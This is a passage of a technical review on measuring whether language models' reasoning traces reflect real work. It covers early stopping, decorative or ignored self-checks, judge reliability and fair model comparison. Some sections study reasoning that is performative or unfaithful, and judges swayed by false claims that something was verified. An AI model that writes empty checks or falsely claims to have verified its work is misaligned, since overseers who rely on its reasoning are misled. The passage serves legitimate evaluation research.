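Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace when the probe's confidence reached 95% on MMLU-Redux and 80% on GPQA Diamond. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the three answer stages and stopped after one "final guess" prediction in the fast version or five in a row in the cautious version. Their probe did much better than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, so it had detected real differences between traces.

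Simpler rules can reduce accuracy. In *CALM* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% on olympiad problems when stopped as soon as its trial answers agreed, compared with 56.4% for complete traces. In the *VERS* experiment, closing the reasoning section once the answer had settled lowered accuracy by 3.9 points overall and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. Some of the later reasoning was therefore correcting mistakes, even after several forced answers had agreed.

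Stopping early can also change many answers while barely lowering accuracy. If later reasoning corrects 6% of answers and spoils 4%, stopping early lowers accuracy by only 2 points, even though the later reasoning changes 10% of answers. Ballon and colleagues found that 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions were answered correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. Researchers who use early exit to judge whether later reasoning matters should therefore report how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled, as well as the change in accuracy.

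## Judging whether a re-check is real

Stopping a trace early shows how all the remaining text affects the answer, but people often need to judge a single passage, such as "Wait, let me verify that." They can look at whether the answer changed afterwards, alter the passage and see whether the answer changes, or ask a competent reader whether the passage really tested the conclusion. Any of these methods can misjudge a good check, because a check that confirms a right answer changes nothing. The best evidence is whether the check would have caught an error.

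### Did the answer change?

Models usually keep their first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%. The researchers call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection and sort reflections by what happened to the answer.

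| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

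The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because a trace usually contains several reflections but needs only one correction. The 426 answers that people checked came from 100 traces, which leaves about 326 reflections after excluding each trace's first answer. Three corrective reflections would raise accuracy by 3 points but make up only 0.9% of the reflections. If 70 of the 100 first answers had been right, those three would have corrected 10% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that get corrected is therefore more informative than the share of reflections that are corrective.

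The confirmatory category also mixes successes with failures, because it includes both checks that correctly pass a right answer and checks that leave a wrong one in place. The method also ignores repairs made before the first candidate answer. If a model catches a sign error halfway through its first calculation, that doesn't count as a reflection.

A reflection that did not improve its own trace could still help train another model. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two standard models on traces cut off at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth, while keeping the total number of training tokens equal. The models trained on traces with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer traces helped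 because they contained several routes to the same answer.

### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach instead of changes of answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. About 6.3% of the traces contained a change of approach. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with such a change were right 2.6% of the time and other traces 16.4%.

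Much of that contrast comes from combining results across tasks. The published rates imply that about 83% of the smallest model's changes of approach occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a change. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced this gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. On crosswords, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether traces with a change did better or worse.

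The remaining 8 points are still only an association, since a model may change its approach because the first one is going badly. To test whether a second look helps, the researchers ran each problem again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

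These numbers imply that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model's first attempt had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same two rates, a model that started at 70% accuracy would lose about 9 points. A stronger model would probably have different rates, but the example shows why a study of re-checks needs to report both rates. Some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the cue to reconsider.

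### Why an unchanged answer doesn't prove a check empty

Suppose a model correctly works out that 17 × 24 = 408. It might then write "Let me verify. 408 ÷ 24 = 17. Good." or "Let me verify. Yes, 408 is right." Neither passage changes the answer, but only the division is a real check. If the model had got 418, dividing by 24 would have given about 17.4 and exposed the mistake, whereas the model could have written the same reassurance with 418 in place of 408.

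Passing a real check makes an answer more trustworthy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its check flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right about 90% of the time (76 out of 84). If the check passed everything, the figure would stay at 80%.

An accurate model with good checks will also confirm most of its answers. If 95% of its first answers are right, the check in this example passes about 92% of all its first answers. The high confirmation rate Kang and colleagues found is therefore not enough to show that the checks were empty.

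The small accuracy gains from re-checking are stronger evidence of weak checking. On the hardest problem sets, the models' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%, which left many errors to repair. But a model can notice a mistake and be unable to fix it, so a low repair rate doesn't show that the models missed their errors.

### Altering the check

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps by changing them. They treated each sentence as a step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded the probability the model then gave to the answer it had reached after its full trace. They repeated this with the step altered, with the earlier text altered, and with both altered. To alter text, they changed its numbers by up to 3. If the step being tested had no numbers, they deleted it.

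The four probabilities give two differences:

necessity = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with the earlier text intact

sufficiency = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with the earlier text altered

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

For the division check, the probabilities of 408 might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

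| Earlier text | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 (necessity) |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 (sufficiency) |

The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31. Necessity alone would make the check look almost useless, because the original multiplication already supports 408. Sufficiency shows that the model can use the check when the earlier work is wrong. In a blog post about the first version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues compare this situation to a logical "or", in which either the earlier work or the check can give the answer on its own.

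They call a step decorative if it has little causal effect, and they counted steps with a score of 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored that low, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these were intermediate calculations, so the problem isn't limited to re-checks. For self-verification steps alone, the blog post reports that 12% and 21% scored below 0.005 in two smaller models.

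The researchers also removed steps and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost it quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. The score therefore does identify text that matters to the answer.

This score is less reliable for deciding whether a check is real. "Yes, 408 is right" could score high because it gives the model the answer, even though it tests nothing. A real check could score low because the model can answer without it. In one example, a Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by less than one in a billion, whether or not the earlier derivation was intact. The model didn't need the check, but it may not have needed the derivation either.

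Forcing an answer right after each sentence can also miss the effect of a check, because a check often works by leading the model to redo a calculation, and the forced answer comes before the model can do so. Altering one sentence at a time may miss the effect of a check that takes several sentences.

Rerunning the model from before and after a step avoids some of these problems, because the model can finish its reasoning. Du and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B and found that, with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. In responses that ended correctly, however, self-checks and steps that dealt with uncertainty were consequential more often than other types of step. This suggests that re-checks can affect the outcome.

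Reruns can also undervalue a step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model can reliably work out each part, rerunning it from before or after a given part leads to the same answer, so the step has no measured effect. Yet a mistake in that part could have made the answer wrong.

A check is also unlikely to affect the answer if the prompt has already fixed it. In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave the model 100 moral dilemmas with its thinking mode on. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict.

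### When a model ignores its own check

A check can contain the right result without affecting the answer. Zhao and colleagues altered a model's earlier reasoning and looked at cases where the self-check that followed was still correct but the model gave the wrong answer. They then tried to make the model use the check by changing its internal activations, a method called steering.

They averaged the activations separately for steps with very high scores and steps with a score of zero. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction and added it to the activations for every word of the ignored check. At the most effective layer, this produced the right answer in about 51% of cases.

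The result suggests that the model could often have used the check but didn't. A comparison with adding a random direction in the same cases would make it more convincing. In a related test, meant to make models disregard a wrong step, random directions corrected 21% to 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems. In the opposite test, meant to make models follow a wrong step they had ignored, random directions changed at most 21.5% of answers, while the researchers' direction changed 14% to 59.5%. This second test is better evidence that the researchers' direction affects whether a model uses a step.

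### What readers can tell from the text

Readers are poor at predicting which steps affect the answer, especially in responses that end correctly. Du and colleagues' trained models ranked steps by importance. Of the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% affected the answer in responses that ended wrong, but only 8% to 16% did in responses that ended right. This may be partly because the step that matters in a wrong response is often the line that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

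Readers can still recognize a real check by judging whether it could have exposed an error, though finding out whether it changed the likely outcome takes an experiment. The division check might have no measurable effect because the model was already certain to answer 408, and a reader would still be right to call it a test.

Language models used to read traces need careful validation. Kou and colleagues took 60 sentences from OLMo-3's traces, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in it. Ten people with PhD-level training discussed the sentences and agreed on which ones revised earlier work. Two LLM judges labeled the same sentences. The researchers weighted the results to estimate how common revisions were in traces from each version of the model.

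| Labels from | Revisions before | Revisions late in training | Kappa with the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

Revisions became half as common during training according to Qwen2.5-7B's labels, but about 12 times as common according to the panel's. The size of the increase is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the panel's later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, but even the low end is above the earlier figure.

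The kappa of 0.64, which would usually pass as reasonable agreement, didn't reveal the problem because Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes were concentrated in the earlier traces, where it labeled too many sentences as revisions. Weighting can increase the effect of such mistakes on the estimated rate. Suppose ten ordinary sentences in a sample represent 95% of a model's text. If a judge wrongly labels two of them as revisions, the estimated rate rises by 19 percentage points, even if those are its only disagreements with the panel.

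The result is a warning about one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, as gpt-oss-20b's labels closely matched the panel's. Qwen2.5-7B also did badly in another audit of 40 passages that followed an inserted word or phrase, finding only 27% of the revisions the panel had identified. The panel members chose their labels together, so there is no measure of how often experts working alone would disagree.

A single kappa for several models can hide the same kind of error. In the moral-dilemma study, for example, the human check gave one kappa for strong and weak verification across all three models, which doesn't show whether the labels were equally accurate for each model.

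### Whether visible checking sways a judge

Text that describes careful checking might make a judge too trusting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models that reviewed restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one, and the evidence of any violation was always visible. They varied the account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation, from no account to a detailed one that falsely claimed the broken criterion had been verified.

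The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whichever account they saw. But as the accounts became more detailed, the average share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In signal detection terms, the judges' sensitivity stayed about the same while their criterion shifted towards rejection.

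The judges erred partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant each piece of evidence described. For the longest account, labeling the evidence reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of false rejection from 96% to 65%, but the rate still rose with the amount of detail. The model's stated confidence didn't help identify these mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

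Chen and colleagues asked the judges whether a recommendation was right, not whether a check was real, so the results apply only indirectly to reasoning traces. The results suggest that a description of checking can make a judge stricter without making it better at finding errors. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence of an error is hidden, and a false "I verified this" could do the most harm in those cases.

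### A procedure for labeling re-checks

The procedure below combines the tests. Steps 1 to 3 need only the text, but step 4 requires a way to restart the model partway through a trace.

1. Mark every candidate answer and every re-check. Treat a re-check as one passage, from the words that announce it to the next candidate answer or the start of new work. A language model can do the marking if people verify a sample. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which splits the trace at blank lines or words such as "wait" and finds the first piece that contains the final answer. This is useful for measuring how much text follows, but it skips earlier wrong answers and so can't count corrections.
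2. Record the answer before and after each re-check. If there is an answer key, report the share of wrong answers repaired and the share of right answers spoiled.
3. Have two people read the question and the trace up to the end of the re-check, with the rest hidden. Ask each of them whether the passage could have exposed a wrong answer, and have them point to the calculation or comparison that could have come out differently. They should work separately so that their agreement can be measured.
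4. For a sample of re-checks, plant an error just before the passage, keep the words that announce the check, and let the model write the rest several times. Do the same without the error. As in the injected-error test, compare how often the model objects in each case, and also record whether it restores the correct value and reaches the right final answer.
5. Before using an LLM judge for step 3, compare it with people separately for each model or training stage, and include ordinary passages in the sample. Also give it copies with phrases such as "let me verify" removed. If its labels change, it is responding to the wording.

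| Result | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The re-check gave a reason to change the answer, and the answer changed | Working check, even if the new answer is wrong |
| The answer stayed the same, and the model objected more often when there was a planted error | Real check that passed |
| The answer stayed the same, and planted errors made no difference over many runs | Probably an empty check |
| The answer stayed the same, and nobody could rerun the model | Readers' judgement only, effect unknown |

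Step 4 tests how well the model checks its work at that point in the trace. It doesn't test the exact passage the model first wrote, because each new run may use a different method. On a moral question without an answer key, a researcher can instead plant a factual mistake, such as reversing who broke a promise, and see whether the model catches it when re-checking.

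## Comparing models fairly

A measurement that works within one model can rank two models wrongly. If one model writes "perhaps" in every other sentence and another hardly ever does, the difference in their hedging rates mostly reflects prose style. A fair comparison requires giving both models the same questions, applying the same rules to the same kind of text, and ruling out other explanations for any difference.

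### Which developers show their traces

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw traces of their hosted models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also provides summaries of GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for its models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

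DeepSeek is more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the V4 models return the chain of thought as text alongside the answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce readable raw traces, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out showing raw traces from the company's hosted models "for the time being".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return summaries, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the three-model moral comparison on newer Claude models.

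| What the developer provides | Examples | What outsiders can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | gpt-oss | Everything, including forced answers and probes |
| Full traces from a hosted service | DeepSeek V4 | Wording, length and readers' labels for re-checks |
| Optional summaries and token totals | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | Approximate length, and how final answers change with the prompt, the effort setting or a repeated run |

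Researchers can estimate the length of a hidden trace from token counts. OpenAI and Google report reasoning tokens separately. Anthropic bills them as output tokens, so a researcher can subtract the tokens in the visible answer. Hedges and uses of "wait" in a summary are much less useful than token counts, because they partly reflect the style of the model that wrote the summary.

Forced answering is usually impossible on these services. Since version 4.6, Claude models have rejected requests that supply the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek ignores reasoning that a user sends back after an ordinary turn, so editing a trace that way has no effect. A low token limit doesn't help either, because OpenAI and Google warn that a model stopped while reasoning may return no answer. Researchers also can't compare Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra with and without reasoning, because both models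 reject requests to turn it off.

A researcher can also put the error in the prompt, by giving the model a worked solution with one wrong figure and asking only for the final answer, then repeating the test with a correct copy. If the model reaches the right answer equally often from both, its hidden reasoning probably catches or bypasses the error. Like the injected-error test, this may overstate how well the model catches its own mistakes.

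### Confounds and remedies

Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same 600 words might count as 780 tokens for one model and 900 for another. This changes both the measured trace length and any rate per 1,000 tokens. When the full text is available, researchers should count words or run both models' traces through the same tokenizer. For hidden traces, they can work out each model's tokens per word from its visible answers and convert the token totals to words. The result is approximate, since a hidden trace may contain more notation than the answer.

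Effort settings are also hard to compare across models. According to DeepSeek, a "low" request to V4 Pro runs at "high", with a change planned for August 2026. Two models set to "low" may therefore do very different amounts of work. It is safer to test each model at several settings and report the tokens used, or to compare models at matched token limits.

How often a model writes "wait" depends heavily on its training text, so a fair comparison uses the models' sensitivity in the injected-error test rather than how often they write the word. Hedging can also be a habit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that hedging in traces varied little between prompt formats, as one would expect from a stable writing style. Scalena and colleagues also took word position into account, counting markers only in the first three words of a sentence, because a word like "actually" in mid-sentence often has nothing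 to do with reconsideration.

As with the moral dilemmas, a long opening summary can make a commitment look late even when it came early in the analysis. Researchers should mark where the summary ends, measure from there, and report the position as both a word count and a percentage. Repetition at the end of a trace can make the commitment look earlier by lowering the percentage, but it doesn't change the word count.

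The rule for commitment must be the same for both models and allow for wrong answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* requires the forced answer to be correct at every later cut. Under this rule, a model that settles immediately on a wrong answer never counts as committed, so a less accurate model can appear to keep its answer open for longer. In that study's arithmetic traces, stable commitment came mostly near the end, even though the model could sometimes give the right answer before any reasoning.

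The researchers in the same study gave traces written at one stage of training to the model at another stage and forced it to answer. This design helps separate the effect of a trace from that of the model reading it. If one model's forced answers settle earlier than another's, swapping their traces could show whether the first model's traces reveal the answer sooner or the model needs less help to find it.

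Questions that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Researchers can measure this by having each model answer without reasoning, then comparing the models on questions of similar difficulty for both. When that isn't possible, a regression can adjust for some of the differences. Wang used the equation

feature = baseline for the model + baseline for the question + β × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + γ × log(length) + error.

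Here β is the difference between right and wrong answers after allowing for the model, the question and the length of the trace. On both H-ARC and Cortes, explicit self-corrections did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers. To compare two models' styles, a researcher would look at the difference between their baselines. The regression is weaker than matching because it gives each question a single baseline, which can't account for a question that is easy for one model and hard for the other.

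Token limits cut off the longest traces, which often come from the hardest questions. Excluding these traces from the analysis makes a wordy model look briefer and more decisive than it is. The best remedy is to raise the limit, and OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. If some traces still hit the limit, researchers should report how many and count them as unfinished. They should also compare median lengths. If fewer than half of a model's traces hit the limit, its median is the same however long the cut-off traces would have run.

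Finally, two models usually differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in how they reason. Comparing one model with reasoning on and off, or at successive training stages, removes most of these differences. A weaker alternative is to compare models that share an architecture but were trained differently.

### Nine models on seven benchmarks

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026) compares nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including three such pairs. Li, Yang and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles to see whether a model's internal state and its text reached the answer at the same time.

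They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a reasoning step. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. The agreement score is the share of steps at which both had happened or neither had. For example, if the model commits at step 2 of a six-step trace and the text first gives the answer at step 5, the two disagree at steps 2, 3 and 4, so agreement is 50%.

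Agreement averaged 61.9%, with model averages ranging from 50.1% for Qwen2.5-14B to 72.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. It varied more between benchmarks than between models. Averaging the published results gives 27% on ProsQA, a graph path-finding task, and 78% on GPQA Diamond. A ranking of models on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

| Model size | Agreement, Qwen2.5 | Agreement, trained on R1's traces | Difference |
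| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 points |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% | +5.6 points |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% | −10.6 points |

The drop at 32B comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro and shrinks to 1.2 points without it. On that benchmark, four of the nine models scored between 89% and 92%, and the other five between 12% and 26%. A gap this wide looks more like a difference in answer format or matching than in reasoning, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

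In one of three checks of the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into another prompt and has the model put it into words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer, so the logit lens seems to miss commitments more often than it detects false ones. But a commitment missed before the text gives the answer counts as agreement between model and text, which can inflate the reported agreement. The researchers' conclusion that true agreement is at least as high as they report therefore doesn't follow.

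The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer, agreed on at least 99.2% of steps in four tests. The third check removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards the answer. This switched up to 55% of answers between right and wrong, but this figure is from 20 problems and the most effective of four removal strengths. Some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model's writing.

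The study's best-known figure is that 58.0% of mismatches occurred after the model had settled on its answer but kept writing. The share ranged from 37.4% for the 32B model trained on R1's traces to 75.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, excluding one model with a technical problem. However, the published criterion requires only that the two measures disagree and that the probability, whether high or low, moves by less than 0.02. The figure can therefore include steps where the answer had already appeared in the text but the logit lens never registered it.

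That probably happened with the excluded model, Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities. All 5,880 of its mismatches fell into this category, yet none of its traces showed the model committing to an answer two or more steps before the text gave it. Across all models, about 85% of the mismatches in this category came from traces without this early commitment. The 58.0% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often models keep writing after they have decided.

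A closer look at 314 traces gives better evidence that such writing exists. The probability of the answer stayed above the threshold throughout 1,704 of the steps in question. Li and colleagues argue that real checking would sometimes have changed the answer. But they selected these steps because the probability barely moved, so a change of answer was very unlikely. A check that confirmed the answer would also have left it unchanged.

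They also tested whether the text at these steps mattered by replacing it with text from another trace. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, but it fell by 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step. This comparison is convincing because they made both replacements in the same trace, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference.

The results don't carry over well to mathematics. When the researchers cut traces at these steps instead of at nearby ones, accuracy was 8.0 points higher on a logical deduction task but essentially unchanged on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that on tasks that need heavy computation, the model may still be working out the answer at that point. In one MATH-500 example, the answer's probability was 0 at the step with the decisive inequality and reached 1 only when the next step stated the result. The logit lens may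 therefore detect that a model is about to write an answer, not that it has solved the problem. The logit lens also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that strongly favors a wrong one looks undecided.

Comparisons should report counts as well as percentages, as the 32B pair shows. In the model trained on R1's traces, the share of mismatches classed as writing after commitment was 20 percentage points lower than in the other model, but the number was almost the same (9,674 compared with 10,096). The share was lower because another type of mismatch, strong disagreement between the internal state and the text, was six times as common.

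Few other studies from 2026 compare surface and substantive measures on the same models. Two that do are by Scalena and colleagues, who counted markers on each side of the commitment boundary, and Henselmans and colleagues, who compared hedges with argument quality. The second study also scored how consistently each model kept to its commitments, and this score correlated at 0.49 with whether the whole defense was sufficient. That figure pools all 6,778 scored defenses, so it may partly reflect differences between models, and the quality scores are judgements of text.

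### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a researcher gives Model X and Model Y the same 100 questions and collects one complete trace from each model per question. The researcher removes opening summaries, counts words instead of tokens, and defines the commitment point as the last change in the forced answer. Two readers who don't know which model wrote each trace label each re-check as strong or weak.

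For each question, the researcher subtracts Model Y's value from Model X's. The 95% interval for the average difference is

average difference ± 1.98 × *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of questions. For hedges, the average difference is 1.7 and *s* is 2.0, so the interval is 1.7 ± 1.98 × 2.0 / 10, or 1.3 to 2.1.

The same formula works for strong checks. A question scores +1 if only Model X's trace contains a strong check, −1 if only Model Y's does, and 0 otherwise. If 8 of the 100 questions score +1 and 31 score −1, the average is −0.23 and *s* is 0.58, so the interval runs from −35 to −11 percentage points. For the commitment point, the researcher takes the median difference. When the 100 differences are sorted, the 40th and 61st are the ends of an interval for the median with slightly more than 95% confidence.

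| Invented results | Model X | Model Y | Difference (X − Y) | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges per 100 words | 3.6 | 1.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 to +2.1 |
| Average words per trace | 640 | 410 | +230 | +131 to +329 |
| Median commitment point | 22% | 58% | −33 points | −41 to −24 |
| Traces with a strong check | 18% | 41% | −23 points | −35 to −11 |

(The difference in the third row is the median of the 100 differences, which need not equal the difference between the two medians.)

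Model X looks more deliberative when judged by hedging and trace length, but Model Y does when judged by commitment point and strong checks. None of the intervals includes zero, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. Trace length can't explain Model Y's extra checks, because its traces are shorter.

These differences might arise because the questions are harder for Model Y than for Model X. Suppose that without reasoning, Model X answers 61% of the questions correctly and Model Y only 38%. The researcher then keeps the 40 questions that are about equally hard for both. On these, the median difference in commitment point shrinks to −9 points, with an interval from −24 to +5. Strong checks appear in 10 of Model X's traces and 20 of Model Y's, a difference of −25 percentage points with an interval from −45 to −5.

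The researcher can conclude that Model Y wrote more strong checks on these questions, including those that were equally hard for both models. Model X may have committed to answers earlier mostly because the questions were easier for it. The results don't show that Model Y's checks catch errors, which would require a test with planted mistakes, or that Model Y would check more on other subjects. The intervals also don't account for labeling bias. If the readers wrongly marked weak checks as strong in 10 of Model Y's 100 traces, correcting those labels would reduce the overall gap from 23 points to 13.

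Averaging the four measures into a single deliberation score would be a mistake. They give opposing results, so the models' ranking would depend on the weight the researcher gave each measure.

### What to disclose

A report that compares how models deliberate should state:

- the model versions, prompts, effort settings and token limits
- whether the researchers read raw traces or summaries
- how many traces were cut off, refused or missing, and how the researchers counted them
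- the full word list, the matching rules and the unit of length
- how the researchers forced answers, defined commitment and handled opening summaries
- each model's accuracy on the same questions, with and without reasoning where possible
- how well the labels agreed with human readers, separately for each model
- the paired difference and interval for every measure, including those that favor the other model
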